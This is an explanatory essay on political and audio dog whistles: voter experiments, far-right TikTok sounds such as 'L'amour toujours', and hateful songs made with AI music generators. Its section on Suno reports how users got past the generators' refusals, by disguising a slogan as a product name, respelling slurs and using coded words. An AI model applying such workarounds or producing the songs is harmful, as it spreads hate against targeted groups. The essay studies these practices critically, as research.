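The coded phrase appealed to the in-group at least as much as openly religious language did, and it barely affected the out-group's impression of the candidate. It did slightly lower the out-group's support. On a similar scale for how likely people were to vote for him, the out-group gave him 3.21 with the code, compared with 3.35 with no religious language and 3.03 with openly religious language.

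More recent experiments found a similar pattern for race. White Christians thought a politician who worried about "anti-Christian bias" would be more willing than a control politician to fight for white people. They also found him less offensive than one who complained about "anti-White bias". Black Christians also found the religious version less offensive, but they did not expect the politician to fight for black people.

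The evidence on covert dog whistles, which listeners do not consciously recognise, is more disputed. *Executing Hortons* (Mendelberg, 1997) tested two explanations of the Horton story's effect. If the story was about crime, as its defenders said, it should have made people who worried about crime keener on tough policies. If it worked through race, it should have made prejudiced people more hostile to policies that help black Americans.

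Mendelberg recruited 77 white students at the University of Michigan from the top and bottom tenths of a scale of racial prejudice. She showed them a real news segment about either Horton or pollution in Boston Harbor, then asked for their political opinions. Prejudice had more influence on opinions about racial policy among those who saw the Horton segment, while worry about crime did not gain influence in the same way. The sample was small, and the "prejudiced" students were only about as prejudiced as the middle of the national population. They were therefore more like ordinary voters, but the study offers little evidence about committed racists.

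A comparison between Horton and Boston Harbor also can't show that a coded appeal works better than an open one. Mendelberg later argued that coded appeals do work better, because white voters reject a message when they notice it is racist. The political scientists Gregory Huber and John Lapinski challenged this in 2006 with two experiments on more than 6,300 people. Participants tended to reject openly racial messages, but coded messages were no better than open ones at making racial resentment affect their opinions.

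This result weakens Mendelberg's argument more than it weakens the signalling models. A politician can gain from a code that persuades no better than plain words if it angers fewer people, and Huber and Lapinski found that people did object to the plain words.

The sociologists Rachel Wetts and Robb Willer studied which white Americans respond to coded appeals. One group read political statements with subtle racial cues, another read openly racist statements about food stamps from the American Freedom Party, and a control group read a senator's complaints about "global warming alarmists" (Brown University, 2019). The coded statements increased the influence of racial resentment on opinions. Wetts wrote in Talking Points Memo that across two experiments, on welfare and gun control, the messages were most effective with white liberals who had above-average racial resentment.

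Conservatives may have reacted less because many of them already opposed welfare and gun control. Resentful liberals had more room to change their views, and probably more reason to avoid thinking of themselves as racist. If so, the people most open to a racial code may also be the quickest to condemn the same message stated openly.

The penalty for openly racist appeals may have shrunk since Mendelberg's experiment. In 2006 Senator George Allen of Virginia began to lose a clear lead after he publicly insulted an opponent's campaign worker of Indian descent. But in 2018 Valentino, who had run the 2002 experiment with the mock Bush advertisement, and two colleagues reported that openly hostile racial messages now activated racial attitudes about as well as coded ones. Anspach (2021), in *Trumping the Equality Norm*, concluded that the norm against open racism had weakened in the Trump era.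 In another survey experiment, white people who felt threatened were more willing to approve of an openly racist appeal and to vote for the candidate who made it.

Codes still have a use, because penalties differ from place to place. A remark that brings a politician no penalty at a rally may still get a user banned from a video platform. The experiments suggest that a prediction about coded hate should specify the audience and the rules, since the same speaker may need a code in one place but not in another.

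### From first use to exposure

In *The utility of (political) dogwhistles*, Sayeed, Breitholtz and colleagues (2024) describe an idealised life cycle in which a dog whistle rises and then declines. They judge a dog whistle by its sensitivity and specificity, terms borrowed from medical testing. A sensitive code reaches most of the in-group, and a specific one goes unnoticed by most outsiders. A new code is specific but not very sensitive, since few people have learned it. Spreading the code makes it more sensitive but also gives outsiders more chances to learn its meaning.

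Codes often emerge when open language starts to hurt the speaker. Saul quotes the Republican strategist Lee Atwater, who said that politicians could use a racial slur in 1954, but that by 1968 it "hurts you. Backfires." So they talked about forced busing and states' rights instead, and later about tax cuts.

Mendelsohn and colleagues looked for this change in the US Congressional Record by calculating what share of speeches from 1920 to 2020 contained racial dog whistles from their glossary. The share began to rise in the civil rights era, after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated public schools in 1954. It kept rising through the 1990s and has since fluctuated at a high level. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the terms came to target Muslims and Latinos as well as black Americans.

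The search could not tell coded uses from literal ones, so it would count a senator who used "property rights" in a dispute over a fence. The glossary may also be biased, because its compilers relied on modern articles and websites, which probably list few codes that people used in the 1920s and have since forgotten. Part of the rise could therefore come from better records of recent codes. Mendelsohn and colleagues present the counts as an illustration of a history that scholars had already established by other means.

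They also tracked who used particular terms, with a standard measure that scores politicians from liberal to conservative by their votes. The politicians who said "property rights" were increasingly conservative on average from the 1960s onwards, while those who said "welfare reform" showed no such shift until the 1990s. A phrase can evidently be ordinary political vocabulary for decades before it becomes a code, so a moderator who checks it only once may reach a conclusion that later becomes wrong.

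Spread is easier to observe online. In *Who leads?*, Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues (2025) tracked three expressions with known coded meanings, "enrich", "globalist" and "re-migration", on two Swedish discussion forums between 2010 and 2024. Flashback has a strong anti-immigrant streak, while Familjeliv ("family life") is mainly about parenting and everyday problems. "Enrich", for example, refers ironically to the supposed benefits of immigration, and its coded meaning is crime and destruction by immigrants.

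Boholm and colleagues used a survey in which Swedes had replaced each expression with what they thought it meant, because counting the words would not have shown whether people were using them as codes. They then used a language model to measure how closely the expression's contexts in each forum resembled the replacements that spelled out the coded meaning. A dog whistle counted as more "intense" when the resemblance was closer.

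For "enrich" and "re-migration", changes in intensity on Flashback helped to predict changes on Familjeliv three to nine months later, but changes on Familjeliv did not predict changes on Flashback. "Globalist" did not follow the pattern reliably. It was almost twenty times as frequent on Flashback, and it was absent from Familjeliv for whole quarters, so the researchers filled the gaps with estimates. The study covers only three expressions, and users of both forums could have been copying a more radical site at different speeds. Either way, the code appears first among sympathisers and some months later on the milder forum.

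People who don't share a code's purpose can spread it much more widely, as television news did with the Horton ad. When Jesse Jackson and Dukakis's running mate, Lloyd Bentsen, accused the Bush campaign of racism, Atwater replied, "Our campaign made no TV commercials about Willie Horton." He apologised much later. Mendelberg recounts that most journalists at the time treated the story as a dirty partisan trick at worst, and that it became notorious as a racial appeal only after the election.

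Exposure then changed who used Willie Horton's name. In the Congressional Record, the politicians who mentioned him in 1988 were extremely conservative on average. Those who mentioned him soon afterwards were much more liberal, and Mendelsohn and colleagues conclude that the name no longer worked as a dog whistle. Liberals were presumably citing it as an example of a racist campaign. A system that searched for the name would therefore have become worse at finding racial appeals as the code became famous, and it would have flagged more people who were criticising them.

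A code can also stop hiding its meaning without losing its users. Van der Does and colleagues use "Let's go Brandon", a catchphrase against President Biden, as an example of how familiarity can make a covert signal open. Once outsiders understood it, supporters could still enjoy saying it, but it no longer hid their opinion. Exposure can also remove deniability for some audiences but not others. Oxford University Press describes how Austrian Nazis post pictures of egg dumplings, Hitler's favourite food, on his birthday. The practice is so well known in Austria that a policeman received a prison sentence for it, but most people elsewhere would not recognise the code.

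In other cases the in-group moves on to a new code. Dunivin and Smaldino (2024), in *Dynamics of covert signaling*, model what happens when outsiders have a reason to learn the signals. In their model, signals may become permanent, new ones may keep replacing those that outsiders have learned, or informative signals may never emerge, depending on how likely detection is and how much it harms the signaler. Stricter detection could at first drive people from open signals into codes and, if it became strict enough, stop them from establishing any.

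Codes can also change meaning while their wording stays the same. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, checked a large collection of dog whistles in speeches and online posts against Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary. Differences in coded meaning were uncommon, but far more frequent in informal language than in formal speeches. An out-of-date list may therefore include a current code but give the wrong meaning for it.

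### Five predictions for AI

These studies are about people, and none measured how well an AI system creates or detects coded audio. The following predictions are inferences from their results.

1. Coded hate will grow where platforms and generators punish or refuse open hate. The signalling models imply this if the audience is mixed, and the rise of coded language in Congress fits it. A strict music generator should therefore receive a larger share of coded requests than a lax one. The total amount of hate may still fall, since participants in the tweet experiment mostly responded to hostile audiences by sharing less. The prediction is weakest for small penalties, which had no clear effect there, and for very strict detection, which may prevent codes from forming.

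2. Checks that examine only the surface form of a message, meaning its words or sounds without their context, will pass codes they have not met before. A coded phrase or melody has the same surface form as an innocent one, so there is nothing in it for such a check to find. van der Does and colleagues expect automated classifiers to miss most covert political signals for this reason, although they did not test any. A blocklist would catch known codes, but it would catch innocent uses along with them.

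3. Exposure will bring replacements, so lists of codes will age. If a platform keeps using the same list, its recall should decline as users adopt new codes. The decline should be faster for online slang than for established political phrases such as "law and order", which can stay in use for decades after critics have exposed them. If penalties are too light to make anyone abandon an exposed code, an old list could remain useful for a long time.

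4. People who are unaware of a code will spread it and shield those who use it deliberately. Every innocent use makes the expression weaker evidence about the speaker, as in Anna's case. On a video platform, a popular sound could lose most of its value as evidence within days. Generators could add to the effect if they repeat coded phrases for users who do not recognise them, because those users would then post the phrases in good faith.

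5. Outsiders, including AI systems, will do worst on new and local codes. A model trained mainly on widely available text will have few examples of a code that only one forum uses, and fewer explanations of it. The Swedish results suggest that even another forum in the same country can be months behind. Mendelsohn and colleagues' tests point the same way, since GPT-3 recognised formal political codes more often than informal online ones. A fair comparison would test a system on codes of different ages from the same community, and its recall should be lowest for those that no journalist or researcher has yet explained.

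## How sound carries a coded message

The voter experiments mostly tested words, and people who missed the coded meaning of "inner city" still understood its ordinary meaning. A melody has no dictionary meaning, so when it works as a dog whistle, listeners have to supply the hateful meaning from memory. Usually they can do this because they know words that someone once sang to it or who used to sing it. On a video platform, pictures and captions can help them.

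Huether sorts hateful uses of sound on TikTok into four types. In "direct lyrical reference", the words themselves are hateful. "Emotive suggestion" mocks or threatens people through mood, as the cheerful march did in the Zelensky video. "Contextual juxtaposition" pairs harmless music with something that makes it insulting. The fourth type is the sonic dog whistle, which only an in-group recognises.

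Huether based these types on fieldwork from 2020 to 2025. She opened new accounts on a separate device, watched what the platforms recommended without liking or commenting on anything, and followed sounds and hashtags from one video to the next. This is a good way to learn how a particular sound works, but she did not count clips, so her article doesn't show which type is most common or how many people use the same sounds innocently. She calls the typology an interpretive framework and does not claim it is complete.

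One tune can also belong to several types. "L'amour toujours" is a direct lyrical reference when people sing the xenophobic slogan to it, and a sonic dog whistle when the tune plays alone.

Even the most explicit type requires some interpretation. Huether's main example is "Harbu Darbu", an Israeli rap song from November 2023 with a line about mice coming out of tunnels. She takes the mice to be Palestinians, but a defender of the song could say that only Hamas fighters were in the tunnels. This defence is weaker for a later verse about bad people getting their punishment, which names celebrities who had publicly supported Palestinians.

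### Sounds that anyone can reuse

On TikTok, a sound also connects videos. When users upload a video with their own audio, the platform labels the audio "original sound" and adds their name. Anyone can then press a "use this sound" button to put the same audio under a new video. The button works the same way for a club hit, a speech or an AI-generated song. Tapping the sound's name opens a page of videos that use it.

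Huether compares such a sound to a hashtag, because people can search for it, and to a meme, because its meaning can change as they reuse it. In one of her examples, a harmless one, a boy's enthusiastic praise of corn went viral in 2022. Other users set his words to music, and hundreds of thousands of videos used the resulting song.

Geboers and Bösch explain why the button makes a hateful sound hard to remove. If TikTok bans the account that first uploaded it, people who have already heard the sound can upload it again under another name, and each copy gets its own page. Early in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, someone turned the song "Good Evening Ukraine" into "Good Morning Russia". Some months later the Russian version had disappeared, but a handful of other pages still carried its audio. Users also speed songs up, slow them down or distort them, perhaps to escape detection.

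When Geboers and Bösch searched TikTok for "L'amour toujours", the first 50 results included a mix of the tune with speech praising Hitler. Users had used the mix as the soundtrack for 1,036 other videos. The post that led the researchers to the mix later went offline, but the account behind it stayed up, along with a post questioning the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust.

Accounts can use the same sound without sharing a view. Geboers and Bösch mapped the sounds in posts with two rival hashtags, one far-right and one anti-fascist. Most of the far-right accounts used mainstream hits, while an anti-fascist account with 21,900 followers used a little-known far-right song to provoke its fans. A moderator who looked only for songs with hateful lyrics would therefore have found this anti-fascist account but missed most of the far-right accounts in the network.

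### How "L'amour toujours" acquired a slogan

The Italian DJ Gigi D'Agostino first released "L'amour toujours" in 1999. Its English lyrics are about love, but people sing the slogan to its best-known part, an instrumental hook. Because the hook has no words of its own, listeners who have learned the slogan can fit it to any recording of the hook.

*From Dance Hit To Propaganda* (2024), by MEMRI, a group that monitors extremist media, traces the new words to social media posts and to a harvest festival in the north-eastern German village of Bergholz on 14 October 2023, where a crowd that included a neo-Nazi chanted the slogan while the song played. The Amadeu Antonio Foundation, which opposes racism and the far right, also says the song became part of far-right culture in 2023, according to DW's *Harmlosigkeit als rechtsextreme Strategie* (2024). In February 2024, trainee civil servants in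 the state of Hesse were accused of chanting the slogan at a disco, as Logan notes in *"Foreigners out" song chanted at police event in Saxony-Anhalt*. The song's German label filed a criminal complaint the following month.

The Sylt video appeared in May, so the code was at least seven months old when most of the country heard about it. The clip, only a few seconds long, shows guests singing on the terrace of the Pony bar during the Pentecost weekend. One of them raises an arm and holds two fingers under his nose to imitate Hitler's moustache. MEMRI argues that the location was decisive because people who associated such chants with neo-Nazis in poor villages now heard them from wealthy young people on a fashionable island.

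Many people who had never heard the slogan then learned it from news coverage. Geboers and Bösch add that TikTok users took another sound from the coverage, the audio of the Sylt singers, and put it under their own videos, some of them in protest. "L'amour toujours" returned to the German singles chart and reached number eight.

Prosecutors dropped most of the Sylt case in April 2025 after concluding that shouting the slogans in the video did not amount to incitement to hatred (Hubenko, 2025, *Germany: Most charges dropped in far-right Sylt video probe*). They charged only the 26-year-old who had made the gestures, and he could avoid a trial by paying €2,500 to charity. If the sung slogan was not a crime here, the tune alone would not have been one either, so moderators can't rely on criminal law to settle what counts as hateful audio.

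### Bans on the tune

Organisers were much stricter than the prosecutors. The head of the Oktoberfest in Munich told the news agency dpa that he would ban the song. According to the dpa report, on Nordot, the song contains nothing extremist but has taken on a clear extremist connotation. Other festivals, discos and bars also banned it, mainly because they feared similar incidents (Baccini, 2024, *What the remake of 'L'amour toujours' in the extreme-right tells us*).

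This fear was reasonable. On 24 May, while the Sylt video was still spreading, two off-duty police officers at a festival in the Bavarian town of Erlangen heard two men yell "Foreigners out!" while the song was playing. The tune alone may have prompted them. DW's *Germany: Racist chants reported in Erlangen after Sylt video* (2024) reports that the festival threw the men out. D'Agostino, who insisted his song was about love, told an Austrian newspaper that banning music does not stop racism.

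Fans at the European football championship in Germany that summer sang the song despite a ban. Ynet's *Germany bans neo-Nazi song rendition chanted by Euro soccer fans* (2024) reports that UEFA, which ran the tournament, and German authorities banned the song, though no nationwide law prohibited it. According to MEMRI, a neo-Nazi channel posted a video of Dutch supporters singing the slogan. Another video showed Hungarian supporters marching to the stadium in Stuttgart, singing the hook on nonsense syllables and carrying a banner that read "Free Gigi". The channel praised them for mocking German censorship.

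A neo-Nazi channel is weak evidence of what the Hungarian fans meant. Supporters across Europe had sung the tune in stadiums for years, and some of these fans may have wanted to annoy the organisers without caring about the slogan. The ban also made their meaning harder to judge. People who sang the hook without the slogan before the ban were probably just enjoying a popular song, but afterwards they could also have been protesting against the ban or hinting at the missing words.

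The ban also covered only one song. nss magazine's *Gigi D'agostino has a bone to pick with the German alt-right movement* describes a later TikTok trend in which young people danced to another D'Agostino hit, "Bla Bla Bla", in a modified version that alluded to the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD).

By January 2026 "L'amour toujours" had appeared in American government posts. *The Nihilist Penguin* (Bösch, 2026) describes a TikTok meme that combined an organ version of the tune with documentary footage of a penguin walking away from its colony towards the mountains. Some users added messages about "saving Europe". On 23 January the US Department of Homeland Security posted its own version, which had more than five million views within three days. Four days later the supermarket chain Lidl used the penguin and the organ music in a TikTok video. The German Foreign Office also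 made a version, apparently to turn the meme into a pro-European message.

Bösch accepts that not every use of the meme is a deliberate extremist signal, but he considers the tune a dog whistle in the American post, mainly because of its history. However, American viewers could easily have known the organ version only from other penguin videos, and the Foreign Office, which must have known about Sylt, evidently thought it could use the music for its own purposes. With so many kinds of users, the sound alone is weak evidence of anyone's persona.

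Exposure has not ended open use of the slogan either. In July 2026, pupils sang it at a school summer party in Stuttgart, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Eklat an Stuttgarter Schule* (2026). This fits the idea that an old code can stay useful if few people have a reason to abandon it. The tune is also too popular for people who don't use it as a code to give up, so it still offers some deniability.

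### Songs with harmless words

The German march "Erika" became a code in a different way. Herms Niel, a composer and Nazi Party member, published it in 1938. In the lyrics, a soldier sings about a heath flower and his sweetheart at home, both called Erika. The words are not political, but German soldiers sang the march throughout the Second World War, and someone who admires those soldiers can play it for that reason. Many other people play it because they like military music, make history videos or want to mock Nazis.

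The tune of "L'amour toujours" can remind a listener who knows the code of a particular slogan, a demand to throw foreigners out. In McCready's terms, that can make it a Type II dog whistle. "Erika" is closer to a Type I dog whistle, which suggests something about the speaker but adds nothing to the message. The song has no missing words to recall, and someone could read an accurate translation of every verse without learning why a neo-Nazi might choose it.

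Recent pop songs can acquire this kind of association too. In October 2025 the Department of Homeland Security set footage of arrests in Portland to "Little Dark Age" by the band MGMT. Gizmodo's *DHS Posts Video Featuring Song Popular With Nazi Creators* points out that the song had become very popular with white supremacists towards the end of Donald Trump's first term, and calls the video an apparent dog whistle. The department denied making Nazi propaganda. The video's caption announced the end of "the Dark Age", so the department had an ordinary reason to choose a song with that title. This does not rule out a second reason, but people who did not already distrust the department had little cause to look for one.

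### Leaving out the lyrics

Geboers and Bösch identify three ways far-right users hide a message while helping it spread. These users can attach the message to a popular song, as with "L'amour toujours", play part of a hateful song within a harmless trend, or set explicit lyrics to an innocent tune.

The trend with the wordless intro is an example of the second method. Its catchphrase, that taste in music is important, tests whether listeners recognize the song. Those who do can show it by quoting some of the lyrics in the comments, while everyone else hears a techno beat. A moderator would often have to read the comments to find out what the post is about, and the lyrics quoted there are usually incomplete.

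Unlike D'Agostino's hook, the intro comes from a song that was hateful from the start, so anyone who identifies the recording can look up the missing lyrics. Identifying the hook leads only to "L'amour toujours", a love song. A good database of hateful recordings might therefore help with the intro, if the software can match such a short extract, but it would not help with the hook.

The trend also makes the song easier to find. When Geboers and Bösch searched for its catchphrase with a new account, the ninth result was a video using the hateful song. Someone looking for an ordinary music quiz could have clicked on it.

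The second song in their study uses the third method. It combines the refrain of a cheerful 1970s song about nights out in Kreuzberg, a district of Berlin, with verses from a 1997 far-right version about killing immigrants and leftists there. In August 2024, the top two TikTok results for the song were the racist version. An AfD fan account with 111,000 followers had posted a performance of the original in September 2023, and Geboers and Bösch suggest that the post might have encouraged extremists to use the remix. They have no direct evidence of a connection, and whoever ran the account may simply have liked the song.

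Sometimes the hateful version comes before the clean one. In May 2025 the American rapper Ye, formerly Kanye West, released a song with a chorus hailing Hitler. Spotify and SoundCloud removed it within hours, but the 25-second chorus kept circulating on TikTok. Ye later reissued the song as "Hallelujah" without the explicit references. Huether argues that the new version kept the emotional force of the old one because its mood and tempo had not changed. The reissue can also work like the intro, because only listeners who remember the first chorus can fill in the missing words.

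### Spoken phrases and tone of voice

Speech can hide a message in a phrase that sounds like something else. Huether's main example of a sonic dog whistle is a TikTok video in which a user spoke a phrase that the text filter had flagged. He was reacting to another video, which showed the Liberty Bell, then a shell, then a black man eating watermelon, an image that draws on an old racist stereotype. He kept repeating "well, well, well", which rhymes with "bell" and "shell". When TikTok warned him about typing the flagged phrase, he called out "Get back to work!" and a whip cracked.

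Some of the clip's signals are much harder to recognise than others. Huether traces the phrase to *The Boondocks*, an animated series that uses a black character who despises black people to satirise racism. Some online groups now use the phrase to mock black people in earnest, but a viewer who knows none of this hears an everyday expression of surprise. Anyone who knows about American slavery can understand the whip and the order to work. Without them, the user could have denied the insult far more easily.

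The phrase also began as an imitation of a particular character, so the delivery may matter as much as the words. Otherwise, tone of voice is the least documented of these carriers. Huether mentions mocking distortions, exaggerated inflections, voice filters and distorted versions of the Muslim call to prayer, but the cases she analyses in detail depend mainly on music or particular phrases. A fake accent could ridicule a group while the words stay polite, and a transcript would record only the words. Measuring how often people use accents this way, and how reliably listeners notice, would require a separate study.

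### Harmless music with a demeaning picture

Music can also ridicule a person who is speaking seriously. Huether describes a TikTok clip from a television interview in which Piers Morgan asks a Muslim political candidate whether he wants to bring sharia law to Britain. The candidate calmly rejects the "caricatures" others impose on him. As he says that word, a bouncing "oom-pah" rhythm starts, like those cartoons use for clumsy characters.

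Huether's view that the music decides how viewers see the candidate is plausible, but a close reading of one video can't show how much the music adds. The clip also carries a caption calling him an extremist, which could have turned viewers against him even without the music. To separate the two effects, a researcher could show some people the clip with the music and others the same clip without it. The test with the mock Bush advertisement used this kind of comparison, changing the pictures while keeping the narration the same.

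Her example of contextual juxtaposition depends even more on the combination. In 2021 TikTok users played "If I Were a Rich Man", from the musical *Fiddler on the Roof*, while a filter called Expressify enlarged their noses, lips and chins. A poor Jewish milkman sings the song, and generations of Jewish audiences have loved the musical. The filter could distort anyone's face and wasn't necessarily connected with Jews. Together, the song and filter resembled antisemitic cartoons about greedy Jews with big noses.

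Any viewer who recognises the song as Jewish and knows the stereotype can make the connection, even if they reject the stereotype. This is closer to Khoo's account, in which listeners draw a conclusion from beliefs they already hold, than to a code that someone has to learn. Some users may therefore have joined the trend because they found the faces funny, without noticing the connection. A moderator who checked the song and the filter separately would have found nothing wrong with either.

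The picture can also be harmless and the sound hateful. In one video that Huether found, a user had replaced the music with Ye's chorus over footage of Orthodox Jewish men dancing at a wedding. A check that recognised the chorus could in principle have caught it.

### Which posts stayed online

The best available evidence on whether coded sounds escape moderation comes from the TikTok posts that Geboers and Bösch followed from August to December 2024.

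Geboers and Bösch began with two nationalist hashtags that were popular around the German state elections in Thuringia and Saxony on 1 September 2024. The paper names Saxony-Anhalt instead of Saxony, but this error does not affect the results. The researchers used text that users had placed over their videos to identify the trend with the wordless intro, then collected posts from the sound pages of the intro and the Kreuzberg remix. They checked the links again in early October and early December.

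Of the 65 posts that combined the intro with ambiguous images, 55 were online in October and 49 (75 percent) in December. The images included motorbikes, tractors, work shoes and a puppet on a string, which far-right users had given their own meanings. Another 38 posts combined the intro with openly hateful text. About 25 of these were online in October and 20 (53 percent) in December.

The gap is unlikely to be pure chance, but the samples are too small to measure it well. A standard calculation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 42 percentage points. Even that range is reliable only if posts disappear independently, which is doubtful because all of a user's posts vanish when the account does. Geboers and Bösch suspect that account deletions explain why the puppet posts seemed to disappear faster than the other cloaked ones.

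Users can also delete their own posts, and TikTok does not tell visitors who took a post down. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish reasons for their removals, but TikTok's files do not identify individual posts, so researchers can't match them with missing links. By December, 16 of the cloaked posts and about 18 of those with hateful text were gone. If users had deleted nine of those 18 and none of the 16, TikTok would have removed about a quarter of each group, and user deletions would account for the whole difference between them. That split is extreme, but people who have written something openly hateful may be more likely to delete it because they regret it or worry that an employer will see it.

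The comparison is also better evidence about text than about sound, since both groups used the same intro. To find out whether leaving out the lyrics protected the posts, a researcher would have to compare them with posts that played the same song with its lyrics.

The Kreuzberg remix is the nearest substitute, and it suggests the opposite. The remix has violent lyrics, yet 89 percent of all posts that used it were online in October and 86 percent in December. Among those that also had hateful text, the figures were 65 and 59 percent. The overall figures include these posts, so the rates for posts without hateful text must have been higher than 89 and 86 percent.

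Geboers and Bösch suggest that few people reported the posts because few people saw them. Posts with the intro averaged 1,821 plays and posts with the remix 1,457, compared with 73,352 for the posts they collected through the far-right hashtag in their network study. TikTok may have kept the two songs out of its recommendations while leaving them in search results. If so, it limited the posts' audience but also made reports less likely.

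More reports might not have solved the problem. Huether reported many hateful sounds during her fieldwork and TikTok removed none of them, though it muted a sea shanty that expressed support for Palestinians. Reporting whole accounts has sometimes worked. Geboers and Bösch describe a 2024 test in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, reported 50 far-right accounts. TikTok eventually banned 23, but by then their videos had at least two million views.

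Removing every post that uses a coded sound would not depend on reports, but it could also remove posts by innocent users. Related research on a different far-right song sampled 36 accounts that used it in posts of Simsons, an East German motorbike brand, and only three were clearly fascist. The fashion for posting the bikes probably began with an AfD poster of the politician Björn Höcke riding one. Even if the 36 were a random sample of everyone using the sound, the true share of fascist accounts could be from about 3 to 22 percent. Some of the other 33 may have kept their politics to themselves, but an innocent user can easily end up among them. Geboers and Bösch give the example of a 13-year-old with a good picture of a bike, who sees other people's bikes and picks the same music.

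## How AI music and voice generators produce coded hate

A generated song is new, unlike the sounds that TikTok users borrow from each other. Unless it imitates a known tune or voice, its melody can't remind an in-group of an old slogan or march, so any coded message has to come from the words or from whatever users later pair with the song.

### From request to song

The process starts with text. In 2024, users of the music generator Suno could type a description of up to 200 characters and get vocals, instruments, a title and cover art in less than a minute, according to the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, in *GAI Music Creation Tool Suno Has Been Weaponized to Promote Hate*. A typical request goes through these steps, though the order can vary:

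1. The user describes a song and may also supply the lyrics.
2. If there are no lyrics, a language model writes them.
3. Software checks the description, the lyrics or both.
4. A synthesis model turns the lyrics into singing and adds the music.
5. The provider may check the finished audio.
6. The user shares the song in the app or posts it elsewhere.

Speech generators usually skip the second step, because the user supplies the exact words.

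Suno warns on a help page that a song may not generate if it includes derogatory terms, excessive profanity or other inappropriate phrases, and that some songs may escape the check. Stability AI's *Why Was My Prompt Flagged?* explains that Stable Audio screens the text of a prompt before producing any sound, mainly to stop people from imitating real musicians. Developers can also use a ready-made check, such as the free one described in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide. It accepts text and images but "doesn't classify audio", and its hate category applies only to text, so a developer who relied on it would have to judge a song by its written words.

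The written words may not match what listeners hear. If someone respells a banned word, it may no longer match the filter's list, but the synthesis model still pronounces it in the usual way. The filter then approves the algospeak spelling, and the finished song contains an openly hateful slur.

With a dog whistle, the filter and the listeners receive the same words. Transcribing the finished song might expose a respelt slur, because speech recognition could restore its normal spelling, but the transcript of a dog whistle would only repeat the same harmless-looking words.

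### Workarounds on Suno

By June 2024, Suno was refusing explicitly violent or hateful prompts, and users of extremist forums were sharing ways around the refusals. ADL reports that one user boasted of getting a song built around a common white supremacist slogan by presenting the slogan as the name of a harmless product.

This is the clearest documented case of a user misleading a generator about what a phrase meant. The slogan consists of everyday words, and the request made sense when taken literally. However, the slogan may have been missing from Suno's filter, in which case the cover story was unnecessary. Submitting the slogan with and without the story could have tested this, but ADL had only the user's boast and the resulting song.

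Several of ADL's other examples involved respelt slurs or words that sound like the name of a group. The synthesis model produced the sounds the user wanted from these lyrics, which the text filter was too weak to recognise. Other songs are openly hostile. One praises the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, and another contains "Germany for the Germans, foreigners out", the slogan from Sylt.

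In one song, the singer promises to teach "globalists" a lesson and accuses them of poisoning food, water and medicine. Antisemites use "globalists" as a dog whistle for Jews, which the model may well not have detected. But even without detecting the coded meaning, a filter could have flagged the lyrics as a threat against a group of people.

ADL describes a "vast library" of such songs but does not count them or report how many prompts Suno refused. Its examples show that the workarounds existed, but not how often they succeeded.

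Six months later, *Melodies of Malice* (Lopes, 2024) reported a larger study of discussions on 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. Users had published thousands of posts about making propaganda music since Suno's release. They swapped instructions, commented on each other's songs and helped beginners fix weak melodies. The generators regularly blocked their requests and banned some of their accounts, so users often tried several platforms before one gave them what they wanted. Like ADL, Lopes found that users evaded these blocks with words that sound like slurs and neutral words with a hidden meaning.

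It is hard to tell from a finished song whether the generator understood a hidden meaning. If the user wrote the lyrics, the synthesis model only had to sing them, and only the text filter could be misled. But Lopes says few users wrote their own lyrics, because chatbots such as ChatGPT gave better results with less work. Verses written by a chatbot can show how it interpreted a code word. If the code word is the name of an animal, verses about the animal's habitat would suggest that the chatbot took the word literally, while verses about bankers would suggest that it had picked up the second meaning. Lopes does not sort the songs in this way.

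On 4chan, users chose words to get past the generator's filter, not to hide anything from each other. A song made this way can become a dog whistle when its maker posts it on YouTube or TikTok, as many of these users hoped to do.

This partly supports the prediction that refusing open hate pushes people towards codes, but many users evidently didn't need them. ArtsHub's *How AI music has become a common fixture of far-right hate* describes a reporter's search for "deport" on Suno and its main rival, Udio, in late 2024. The results included many songs attacking Muslims, Asians and Africans, one of which moderators could have found by its title, "Racist Anthem".

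In all of ADL's and Lopes's examples of coded requests, the user knew the code, so these examples are not evidence that a generator will add a coded phrase for a user who has never heard of it.

### Songs that reached the charts

The AI songs with the largest audiences have mostly been open about their message. Guinness World Records lists "Verknallt in einen Talahon" ("In Love with a Talahon") as the "First fully AI-generated track to enter a national music chart". This is the German song Geboers and Bösch discuss, about a white woman and a criminal foreigner. The Austrian producer Josua Waghubinger, who calls himself Butterbro, made its music, vocals and artwork with Udio. The song entered the German singles chart at number 48 on 15 August 2024 and spent a week at number three on Spotify's global chart of viral songs.

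The song's stereotyping is explicit, with lyrics that give the boyfriend a knife in his bag, though the title might look like a code to someone who doesn't know the word "Talahon". New Lines Magazine's *Talahon on Trial* traces the word to an Arabic phrase meaning "come here", which Germans turned into a label for a stereotype of young Arab men who wear tracksuits and challenge people to fights. Guinness calls the song a parody. Since the lyrics had no hidden meaning for Udio to miss, whether it should have refused the song depends on how much stereotyping its rules allow in a joke.

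In November 2025 a Dutch song called "We Say No, No, No to an Asylum Center" reached the top of Spotify's global viral chart (Down, 2025, *Three AI-generated songs top Spotify and Billboard charts*, The Guardian). Its maker, who calls himself JW "Broken Veteran", used AI for the vocals and production. The song peaked at number five in the Dutch singles chart, and critics have described its lyrics as far-right and xenophobic, according to the encyclopaedia article *Wij zeggen nee, nee, nee, tegen een AZC*. The message is again explicit in the title. A generator that refused every song against asylum centres would also block a legal political opinion, so this case is only weak evidence of a failed filter.

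The distributor DistroKid took the song off streaming services that month. Its maker told Ad Valvas, a magazine at VU Amsterdam, that he had not removed it himself. Opponents had pushed a rival song to the top of Spotify's Dutch ranking. Some streamed it on mute for hours before learning that muted plays did not count. A high chart position can therefore reflect organised streaming as well as popularity.

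Charts will also become less useful for tracking these songs. *Partly AI-generated folk-pop hit barred from Sweden's official charts* (Milmo, 2026) describes a song that the Swedish chart excluded although it had topped Spotify's ranking there. *AI generated music. Banned from the charts, but still in your playlist* (Barnett, 2026) reports that Australia's chart company decided in August 2026 to drop AI-generated tracks, while the streaming services kept them. Both decisions concern how music is made, so they would apply regardless of a song's lyrics.

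Open propaganda has continued on streaming services. In October, the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал reported on hundreds of songs that praise Russia's occupying forces and justify the war, and named Suno and Udio as the tools used to make them (*Росія завалює стримінги ШІ-піснями з антиукраїнською пропагандою та прославленням війни*, 2026).

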